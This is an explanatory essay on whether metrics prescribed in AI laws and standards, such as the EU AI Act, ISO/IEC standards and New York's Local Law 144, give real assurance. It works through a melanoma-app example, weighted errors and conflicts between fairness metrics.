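# Prescribed metrics in AI standards and whether mandated measurement provides real assurance

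## What are prescribed metrics, and what would count as assurance?

A metric is a defined quantity computed from test or operating data, such as the share of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's answers that are correct. It becomes a prescribed metric when a law or technical standard specifies it and requires developers to measure it, report it or reach a certain value. Other rules require developers only to measure something sensible and justify their choice. Prescribed metrics make it easier to compare systems and check compliance, but people disagree about whether they also give good reason to believe that a system is safe or fair.

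### Four outcomes and four formulas

A phone app might examine a photograph of a mole and report whether it is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Software that sorts cases into categories like this is called a classifier. Each person who uses the app falls into one of four groups.

| | Person has melanoma | Person does not |
|---|---|---|
| App answers "melanoma" | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
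| App answers "no melanoma" | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The most common metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity, also known as recall, = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of people with melanoma whom the app catches.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without melanoma whom the app clears.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
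- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right.

Accuracy is the most familiar of these and can be the least informative. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app whose makers claim "99.8% accuracy" at detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by always answering no.

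Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people use the app and 20 of them have melanoma. The program that always answers no makes 20 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but its sensitivity is zero. Now suppose a better app catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 499 of the 9,980 healthy users. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%, but its accuracy is only about 95%, lower than that of the program that never detects melanoma.

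Precision has a different weakness. A precision figure means little to a reader who does not know who took part in the test, because precision depends on how common the disease is among them. The better app raised 517 alarms, of which 18 were correct, a precision of 3.5%. If the same app were used in a specialist clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have melanoma, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would raise 1,800 correct alarms and 400 false ones, a precision of 82%.

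So a metric needs a test protocol, which sets what data to use, how to sample them, how to score the answers and who runs the test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems, and it sets part of the protocol. The pass mark is the value a metric must reach for the system to be accepted.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much the protocol can affect measured accuracy. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups, and compared its labels with those of human coders. The default set-up agreed with the human coders 69.6% of the time. When Yorke kept only the 908 of 1,199 questions on which all eight set-ups gave the same label, the default's accuracy rose to 79.0%, although none of its labels had changed. A developer could sincerely describe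 that filter as removing ambiguous questions.

### A ladder of prescription

Rules about metrics differ mainly in how much they leave open, and it helps to arrange them on a ladder.

| Rung | What the rule requires | The melanoma app | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure something suitable and justify the choice | The maker picks sensitivity and explains why | The metric, the test and the acceptable level |
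| 2 | Report a named metric | The maker must publish sensitivity | The test and the acceptable level |
| 3 | Report it under a fixed test protocol | The maker must publish sensitivity as an outside laboratory measures it, on 5,000 phone photographs with biopsy results as the reference | The acceptable level |
| 4 | Reach a pass mark | Sensitivity in that test must be at least 95% | How to get there |

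On accuracy, the European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, stands on the first rung. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their makers must declare the levels and the metrics in the instructions for use. High-risk covers a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, along with certain regulated products. Makers must also justify their choice of metrics in their technical documentation, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain. The Commission takes "accuracy" in the Act to mean a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, not the formula above, so a maker might well show it through sensitivity or another metric.

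Yorke found that first-rung rules were the norm in 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services. The documents expect testing but leave important choices about metrics and thresholds to providers and public bodies. One UK testing framework mentions a threshold, that reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, but only as an illustration.

The rungs are in logical order, but real rules can skip one. For example, a rule can set a pass mark without fixing the protocol. That pass mark is weaker than it looks, because the developer can choose an easy test. In Yorke's experiment, the default set-up would have missed a 75% pass mark when scored on the full set of questions but met it when scored on only the filtered ones.

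Prescribing metrics more tightly also has a drawback, because public services differ and an organisation that knows its own task may pick a better metric than a distant committee could. Yorke accepts this as a legitimate reason for delegating the choice, provided the organisation backs it with evidence.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Laws can prescribe metrics, but much of the technical detail of AI regulation is in standards. HZN, Croatia's national standards body, defines a standard as a document that people agree by consensus and a recognised body approves, and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Recognised bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025)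 places standards between laws, which state broad aims such as fairness, and the test procedures and metrics that put those aims into practice. One of its examples is ISO/IEC TS 4213, which specifies methods for assessing how well machine-learning classifiers perform.

Standards are voluntary, whereas technical regulations are mandatory, according to a teaching unit on trade law from the Jean Monnet Program. The EU has a procedure through which a standard can carry legal weight while remaining voluntary.

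The process begins when the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard from one of three recognised European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For the AI Act, a joint CEN and CENELEC committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, with experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend as observers and do not write the text. The make-up and openness of this process are disputed, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, has complained about them to the European Ombudsman.

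Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows this harmonised standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means the law takes it to meet the matching legal requirement. A public authority that doubts the system has to prove that it falls short. Developers may still prove conformity some other way. If no adequate standard arrives, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, these create the same presumption. Developers who depart from them must justify that their solution is at least equivalent.

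The first standard written for the AI Act went through this procedure in 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. A presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. If the maker of a melanoma app follows EN 18286, the presumption applies to how the company manages quality, not to how many melanomas the app catches.

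Somebody then has to check that the requirements hold for a particular system. The Act's name for this is conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils them. A provider may be its own assessor. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, set out who checks what:

- Providers of systems for education, employment, law enforcement and most other listed uses assess themselves, with no outside body involved.
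- Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an outside assessor that a public authority has designated, must examine their quality management and documentation.
- Makers of regulated products, medical devices among them, follow the procedure that already exists for the product.

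For biometric systems, then, following a harmonised standard can remove the outside check as well as shift the burden of proof. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that after a successful assessment the provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, and that a substantial modification of the system triggers a new assessment.

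### Compliance and assurance

These mechanisms establish compliance, which means meeting the written requirements of a law or standard, regardless of how the system later behaves in use. Assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. Some sources use the word differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, uses it for an activity, the combined examination of a system and the process behind it, and prefers it to "audit" because "audit" sounds more punitive. Defining assurance as justified confidence has the advantage of allowing for cases where a company carries out every assurance activity on a checklist and still gives nobody good reason to believe any particular claim about its system.

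The definition requires a stated claim, and "the app is safe" is too vague to test. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), an article on the Chinese vocabulary of safety and security, a reviewer needs to identify the claim itself, how much of the system it covers, the kind of risk it concerns and the evidence behind it. For the app, a workable claim might be that adults who photograph their melanoma at home with a recent phone receive a warning at least nine times in ten.

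Evidence alone does not establish that claim. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) covers a very different kind of system, but its account of justified confidence applies here too. The account has three parts: claims, evidence, and an argument that explains why evidence from a test supports a claim about the system in service. Suppose the app's maker reports 90% sensitivity on photographs from a dermatology clinic. The argument would have to show that blurry kitchen snapshots resemble clinic photographs in the respects that affect the app's accuracy. Without that argument, the maker has only what Richard and colleagues call "the appearance of assurance", even if it has complied with every rule in force.

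Compliance with a prescribed metric gives assurance only if the score justifies confidence in a claim about the system in use. This requires four conditions to hold, and confidence in the claim can be no greater than confidence in the least certain condition.

First, the number has to be right, which is harder than it sounds. The US standards agency NIST points out in AI 800-3 that "accuracy" on a benchmark can refer to the benchmark's own questions or to the wider class of questions they stand for. Evaluators often average the scores without specifying which they mean, although the two call for different estimates of uncertainty. Results can also vary between identical runs. When Yorke ran the default set-up five times unchanged, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent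 practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". A fixed test protocol, the third rung, is mainly useful for getting the number right.

A correct number must also reflect the property people care about, which measurement specialists call the construct. A score's validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of that property. Yorke's eight set-ups had similar scores, between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. On 191 questions, all eight agreed with each other but disagreed with the human coders, so a consistency metric would have counted those answers as successes. The human coders may have been wrong on some of them. A poor choice of metric matters more when a rule prescribes it, because it then affects every developer the rule covers.

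A pass mark also creates pressure to raise the score, because it turns a measure into a target. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target. For example, the app's maker could train on photographs much like those in the official test, which would raise the score more than it improved the app's performance in people's homes. Raising a score without a matching gain in the underlying property is called gaming, and it need not involve fraud.

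Finally, the property has to matter in use, and Yorke's results show how much this depends on the purpose. The same five topics were the most common under every set-up, so the unstable labels would not matter to a reader who only wanted the broad picture of what Parliament asks about. But the two largest topics swapped places under three set-ups, which would mislead a reader who wanted to know which came first. In the melanoma example, 90% sensitivity helps a patient only if the warning leads to a doctor's appointment in time, and the 499 healthy people with false alarms will be asking for appointments too. A rule that covers only tests before sale does not address what happens in use, however high it is on the ladder.

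## What do AI standards and laws require to be measured, and why?

Most AI standards and laws call for developers to measure their systems but let them choose the metrics. Two rules go further. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools (an impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group), and China's generative AI standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets pass marks.

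| Instrument | What it is | Who picks the metric | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law on high-risk systems | The provider | 1 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models | The provider | 1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard on how an organisation manages AI | The organisation | 1 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | International specification on measuring classifiers | The organisation, from a menu with fixed formulas | 1 |
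| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US guidance | The organisation | 1 |
| Local Law 144 | City law on hiring tools | The city | 2 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Chinese standard for generative AI services | The standard's drafters | 4 |

### The AI Act asks for a number and a defence of it

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness (resilience to errors and faults) and cybersecurity in about a page. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their accuracy metrics must be declared. The article contains no formula or minimum value.

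Article 9 also requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*. A probabilistic threshold limits how often a system may fail. For example, the maker of the melanoma app could decide before testing that the app must catch at least 90% of melanomas. So the Act does require a pass mark of sorts, but each provider sets its own.

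The provider then has to defend these choices in its technical documentation. The list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* page includes:

- the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts", with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used
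- any trade-offs the provider made between the Act's requirements
- "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system".

A conscientious app maker would use the second item to report how well the app works on dark skin as well as light, and the last to explain why it chose sensitivity over plain accuracy. But Annex IV does not define "appropriateness", so a superficial explanation might be enough. Regulators and notified bodies can read the explanation in the technical documentation, while a clinic that buys the app gets the instructions for use, which contain the declared numbers but need not contain the reasoning behind them.

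Under Article 15(2) of the Act, the European Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with benchmarking authorities and authorities in metrology, the science of measurement. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page, which gives the reasoning behind the article, connects this duty to EU law on measuring instruments such as shop scales and electricity meters. That law aims to ensure accurate measurement and fair commercial transactions. Shopkeepers cannot choose their own definition of the kilogram, and the law limits how far off a scale may be. AI has nothing comparable yet, and the Commission's duty to encourage benchmarks does not require anyone to use them.

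### European standards are late, and the accuracy standard is among the latest

More precise requirements would come from harmonised standards. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later moved to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026.

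In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC switched to a faster procedure for developing standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes it as exceptional and temporary. National members and other stakeholders can still comment on each draft in a public enquiry. If the result is positive, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote, in which case they deal with the comments in the next version. They aimed to have standards by the last quarter of 2026.

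The EU also postponed the law itself, partly because the standards were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Article 15 therefore does not yet bind any provider.

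EN 18286 remains the only standard for the EU AI Act listed in the Official Journal. It covers Article 17, on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026). No listed standard covers Article 15.

The standard meant to cover accuracy belongs to a draft series, prEN 18229, and its part number has changed. Serbia's standards body, ISS (2025), listed Part 2 of the series as accuracy and robustness. In *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the first three parts are logging, transparency and human oversight. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and robustness is Part 5. One page of the official German listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency.

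DIN's newer entries date the separate accuracy and robustness projects to 4 August 2026. The risk management standard was further along by then, since CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) had gone to public enquiry in May.

StandICT.eu describes the accuracy part as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. With a scope that broad, it is unlikely to set a numerical minimum for accuracy, because a single level would hardly suit both exam-marking software and border-control systems. It could still standardise how providers choose and report metrics.

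A related draft, CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (prEN 18281), gives a better idea of what European accuracy standards may look like. It covers computer vision, software that interprets images, and went to enquiry in March 2026. It defines about 40 metrics, gives the mathematics for each and specifies which details developers must report so that others can reproduce the result. It also matches metrics to tasks, gives typical score ranges and sets requirements for test data.

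The details of a metric matter because two teams can use it and count differently. Suppose software has to find a mole in a photograph by drawing a box around it. Developers often judge the box by its "intersection over union", the area that the software's box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 10 millimetres square and the software's is 3 millimetres too far to the right, the shared area is 70 square millimetres and the total area is 130, so the result is about 54%. A team that requires 50% would count this as a correct detection, while a team that requires 75% would count it as both a miss and a false alarm.

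The draft sets definitions but deliberately does not choose one metric for everyone, on the grounds that a single universal metric would give "misleading or even meaningless results". It also warns that its metrics are measurements at one point in time, under defined test conditions, and do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in every setting. These limits are sensible, and they leave a developer who follows the whole document a great deal of choice.

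The timetable is tight even for this draft. CEN lists its publication date as 3 March 2027. The European Commission's current request to the standards bodies, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it.

### General-purpose models and the computing-power threshold

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which have applied since August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing records that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. Instead, the Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code helps a developer show compliance but does not create a presumption of conformity.

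The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers who sign up must write a safety and security framework that defines measurable levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and explains which levels they would accept. They must then evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. As with Article 9, developers set their own thresholds, and the code does not list benchmarks or give a score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

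Other parts of the code concern the organisation and involve no measurement of the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of these, Commitment 8. It requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring risk, to give those people enough staff, money and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities, much of which an outsider could verify without running the model.

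The Act sets one exact number for general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computer chips perform. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 12 days. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold.

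Training compute is a prescribed metric with a fixed threshold, used to decide which models deserve scrutiny. It is a rough guide to capability, but two models trained with the same computing power can behave very differently, and a model that falls just below the threshold has not passed any safety test.

### International standards and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known international standard on managing AI. An organisation can get an outside certificate for it, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. The organisation decides what it needs to monitor and measure, how and when. It also defines its own checks for each AI system and the criteria for using them. A certificate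 held by a company that makes a melanoma app would therefore show that the company has a process for choosing and reviewing its measurements, but not what those measurements are.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no legal weight under the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act's final text, and it did not become a harmonised standard.

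Other ISO/IEC documents come closer to the numbers. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023) offers a shared vocabulary for qualities such as robustness and transparency, and the catalogue summary describes it as supporting measurement "without prescribing particular metrics". ISO/IEC TS 4213, the specification for classifiers, covers precision, recall and the F1 score, among other metrics. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

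F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

A shared formula is useful, and CEN's computer-vision draft relies on TS 4213 for its classification metrics. But F1 includes precision, so it too depends on how common the disease is. The melanoma app's F1 is 36/537, or about 7%, in the general population and 3,600/4,200, or about 86%, in the specialist clinic. According to the data sheet from Luxembourg, ISO and IEC are developing TS 4213 into a full standard that also covers regression (predicting a quantity), clustering and recommendation. The full standard will cover more metrics, but users will still need to pair them with a test protocol.

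In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and organises risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation identifies the risks of a system in its setting. Under Measure, it should select metrics for those risks, starting with the most significant, and demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of actual use. It should also involve people who did not build the system and check regularly whether the metrics are still appropriate.

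Under Measure, an organisation should also document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. The app's maker might write down that it does not know how many users with a melanoma will see a reassuring answer and put off seeing a doctor. A fixed list of metrics would have no natural place for that admission, although it bears directly on whether the app is safe. The framework's weakness is that it is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how seriously to take the exercise.

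### The case for fixing metrics

The people who want more precise rules have several reasons, and the reasons do not all support the same rung.

One reason is comparability. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that learning from assessments depends on "structured, comparable, and traceable verification evidence", which remains fragmented across organisations, disciplines and uses. If one app maker declares its sensitivity and another its precision, a clinic cannot tell which app is better. Making both declare F1 would not help much if one tested in the clinic and the other on the general public, as the scores of 7% and 86% show. Comparability therefore needs the third rung, a fixed metric with a fixed test protocol, but only within one kind of use. Nobody has to choose between a melanoma app and a hiring tool, so a standard that covers every sector may be the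 wrong way to achieve comparability.

Fixed metrics would also leave developers less room to report only the numbers that flatter their systems. The melanoma app could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy or 90% sensitivity and leave out that only 3.5% of its alarms were right. The Commission's Recital 74 page urges providers to describe performance without "misleading statements", but providers can still choose which true statements to make. The requirement to define metrics before testing helps a little, since developers can't run the official test and then pick the metric with the best result. They can still run informal trials first and define their metrics afterwards. Requiring everyone to report the same named metrics would remove most of this freedom, and that takes only the second rung.

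A stronger argument for pass marks is that they make rules easier to enforce. In its 2025 request, the Commission asked that standards include, where applicable, "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance". If a regulator finds an app with 88% sensitivity and the rule demands an "appropriate" level, it has to argue that 88% is too low given the app's purpose, the state of the art and the alternatives, against a company that knows the product far better. If the rule sets a pass mark of 95% and a test protocol, the regulator has to show one test result. This matters particularly in the EU, where many providers assess themselves and the regulator may first see a system only after something has gone wrong.

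Companies also want precise requirements so that they know in advance whether they are complying. An official at the Dutch data protection authority told Euronews (2025) that standards are "a way to create certainty for companies" and let them demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists legal certainty among the benefits. Some policy researchers want something firmer than "appropriate" too. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, has a section on finding an "operationalisable benchmark for appropriate accuracy". But legal certainty does not require a metric. EN 18286, for example, gives companies certainty about Article 17 by specifying a management system.

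Finally, the European Commission argues in its request that harmonised standards help ensure equal conditions of competition, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, and indirectly lower costs for consumers. Standards would save a company effort under Annex IV, because a provider that applies listed standards can name them in its documentation, while one that does not must describe in detail how it met each requirement. A start-up without a statistician would presumably rather follow a published method than invent and defend its own. Whether this would save it money overall depends on the method. If the method required thousands of photographs with biopsy results, a start-up might lack the data that a large manufacturer might already have.

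These arguments all assume that suitable people choose the metrics. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) commented on the Commission's original 2023 request that it was unclear how the Commission would check whether standards uphold the public interest, given that some participants in the standards bodies have business models that may not serve it. Developers have an incentive to choose metrics that suit them, but some of the experts on a standards committee work for the same industry, and the metric they chose would apply to everyone.

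## What value judgements does fixing a metric settle?

A committee that fixes a metric for everyone also decides how much one kind of mistake matters compared with another, even if its members never discuss this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough: which metric to use, how to combine several metrics, what data to measure them on and what score to accept. They call them "techno-normative" because each is technical in form but involves a judgement about which harms people should tolerate.

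### The price of a missed cancer

In the earlier example, the program that never detects melanoma was more accurate than an app with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 100,000 users, 200 of whom have melanoma, that app would find 180 cancers and raise 4,990 false alarms.

The useless program wins because accuracy counts every mistake equally. But a false alarm usually costs someone a period of worry and an unnecessary examination, while a person with a missed melanoma may go without treatment. One way to reflect this is to count each missed cancer as *w* false alarms:

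weighted errors = *w* × missed cancers + false alarms

If a missed cancer counts as much as a false alarm (*w* = 1), the program has 200 weighted errors and the app has 5,010. If a missed cancer counts 100 times as much (*w* = 100), the program has 20,000 and the app has 6,990. The ranking reverses at a weight of about 28, because the app raises about 28 false alarms for every cancer it finds.

Now suppose two more apps are on the market, a low-alarm app with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity and a high-alarm app with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table also shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

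| System | Cancers found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Best if one missed cancer counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anyone | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | 50% | fewer than 10 false alarms |
| Low-alarm app | 100 | 998 | 98.9% | 15.4% | 74.5% | 10 to 50 |
| Original app | 180 | 4,990 | 95.0% | 6.7% | 92.5% | 50 to 499 |
| High-alarm app | 190 | 9,980 | 90.0% | 3.7% | 92.5% | more than 499 |

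Each system is the best choice for some value of *w*, and no amount of further testing would show which value is right.

A standards committee would probably avoid plain accuracy for an app like this and choose a combined score such as F1 or balanced accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that existing standards recommend some of these. Combined scores also contain weights, but these are harder to see. Balanced accuracy averages sensitivity, measured on the 200 people with melanoma, and specificity, measured on the 99,800 without it. One missed cancer therefore counts as much as 499 false alarms, which is why the original app and the high-alarm app tie. In the specialist clinic described earlier, where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have melanoma, the same formula counts a missed cancer as only four false alarms.

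F1 ranks the low-alarm app first, although that app misses half the cancers. The weight F1 gives to missed cancers relative to false alarms changes with the score itself. If an app finds one more cancer, its F1 stays the same when it also raises 2/F1 − 1 more false alarms. For the original app, this is about 29 false alarms in the general population and 1.3 in the clinic. A committee might have reasons to value a missed cancer differently in the two places, but it seems unlikely to choose those numbers deliberately.

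One version of the F-score has an adjustable setting, β, for people who care more about recall than precision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the effect of β is not proportional, so even a committee that knew its priorities would struggle to choose a value that reflected them. In this example, the low-alarm app still scores higher when β is 2, and the original app overtakes it only when β is above about 4.5.

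Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately shows the trade-off between them, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see this as a clear gain for anyone checking the system, but somebody still has to decide which pair of numbers is acceptable.

A hospital that declines to name a weight still applies one when it chooses an app. If it buys the original app instead of the high-alarm app, it accepts 10 more missed cancers to avoid 4,990 false alarms, whatever its managers think about comparing the two. Some people object to using a weight at all, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that putting a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service on one scale is ethically controversial.

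### The people in the test data

The choice of test data determines how much each group's errors affect the score. Suppose a test of a melanoma detection app contains 1,000 melanomas, 950 on light skin and 50 on dark skin, and the app catches 92% of the first group and 52% of the second. Its overall sensitivity is 90%. With equal numbers from each group, the same app would score 72%.

Both figures are valid. The 90% describes what happens across a population like the one in the test, and the 72% gives each group equal importance. Fixing the test data in a standard settles the choice between them; otherwise, the developer chooses.

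Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or age, the same in the training and test data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 200 melanomas would leave an average of five in each. Developers may then match each characteristic separately, and the test data can have the right shares of women and of Black patients but hardly any Black women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that discrimination against such a group could go unnoticed. They add that phone type and how hard a mole is to judge might matter, so a developer has to decide which differences to track.

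### The acceptable score

The judgement about harm is most explicit in a pass mark, because it sets how far short of perfect a system may fall. Setting one by comparing the app with a human doctor still requires choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with an average dermatologist or the best one, and whether the app has to outperform the doctor on every metric or only one.

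The right comparison also depends on how the app is used. If a hospital uses it to replace yearly dermatologist check-ups for high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologists. If it supplements visits to a general practitioner, for people who would otherwise get no skin check, a lower score may be enough. A triage tool, which only sorts patients by urgency, could reasonably score below the procedure it precedes. A single pass mark for "melanoma detection" would be too strict for some uses or too lenient for others.

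Setting a mark for only one metric can also lead to bad decisions. The 95% sensitivity mark in the earlier example would reject the original app and accept the high-alarm one. It would also accept a program that tells all 100,000 people they have melanoma. A sensible rule would need a minimum specificity too, and the two marks together would fix roughly how many false alarms the committee will accept for each cancer found.

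### Fairness metrics that exclude one another

With fairness, fixing one metric can make it impossible to satisfy another. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Group A and group B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will in fact reoffend. These proportions are the groups' base rates. Here are three tools the court might buy:

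| | Precision (A / B) | Sensitivity (A / B) | Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 75% / 75% | 60% / 60% | 20% / 5% |
| Tool 2 | 75% / 75% | 15% / 60% | 5% / 5% |
| Tool 3 | 92% / 75% | 60% / 60% | 5% / 5% |

Each tool treats the groups equally on two of the measures and unequally on the third. Tool 1, for example, has 75% precision, so it makes one wrong flag for every three correct ones. It correctly flags 300 people in group A and 120 in group B, so it wrongly flags 100 and 40. Group A has 500 non-reoffenders and group B has 800, so a non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged (20% against 5%).

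Chouldechova published the general relation in 2017. If *p* is the base rate, then:

share wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

When *p* differs between groups, at least one of the other quantities must differ too, unless the tool's flags are all correct or all wrong.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their first condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who receive a 30% risk score reoffend. The other two are kinds of balance. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and the average score of non-reoffenders should also be the same in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly, giving every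 reoffender a score of 100% and everyone else 0%.

In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, both sides could be right about the numbers. As *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) explains, the company behind COMPAS showed that its scores were calibrated, while critics objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been labelled high risk.

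People in different positions have reason to want different metrics. A judge may want a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours equal precision. A defendant who is not going to reoffend may care more about having the same chance of being wrongly flagged as anyone else. If a standard mandated equal precision across groups, Tool 3 would fail, even though both of its error rates are the same in each group. New York's impact ratio would compare the share of each group that is flagged, and none of the tools flags equal shares. The same arithmetic applies to the melanoma app, because melanoma is much more common among people with light skin.

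The choice of metric also affects how much a rule would change existing tools. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* reports that scores are often calibrated by default when the training data contain enough information to predict group membership. Requiring calibration might therefore change very little, while requiring equal error rates would make many developers alter their tools.

### Who should decide?

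EU product law tries to separate political questions from technical ones by having legislators set essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think this works less well for AI than for products such as lifts, because so many of the value judgements are in the technical detail. The accuracy standard is unlikely to set a minimum score because its scope is broad and because, as they also point out, standards committees usually avoid hard ethical questions and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates. That leaves the provider to decide what score is acceptable, and a regulator may review the decision later.

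The European Commission would like standards to be more definite than that. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it checks whether standards leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether their tests are reproducible. When officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

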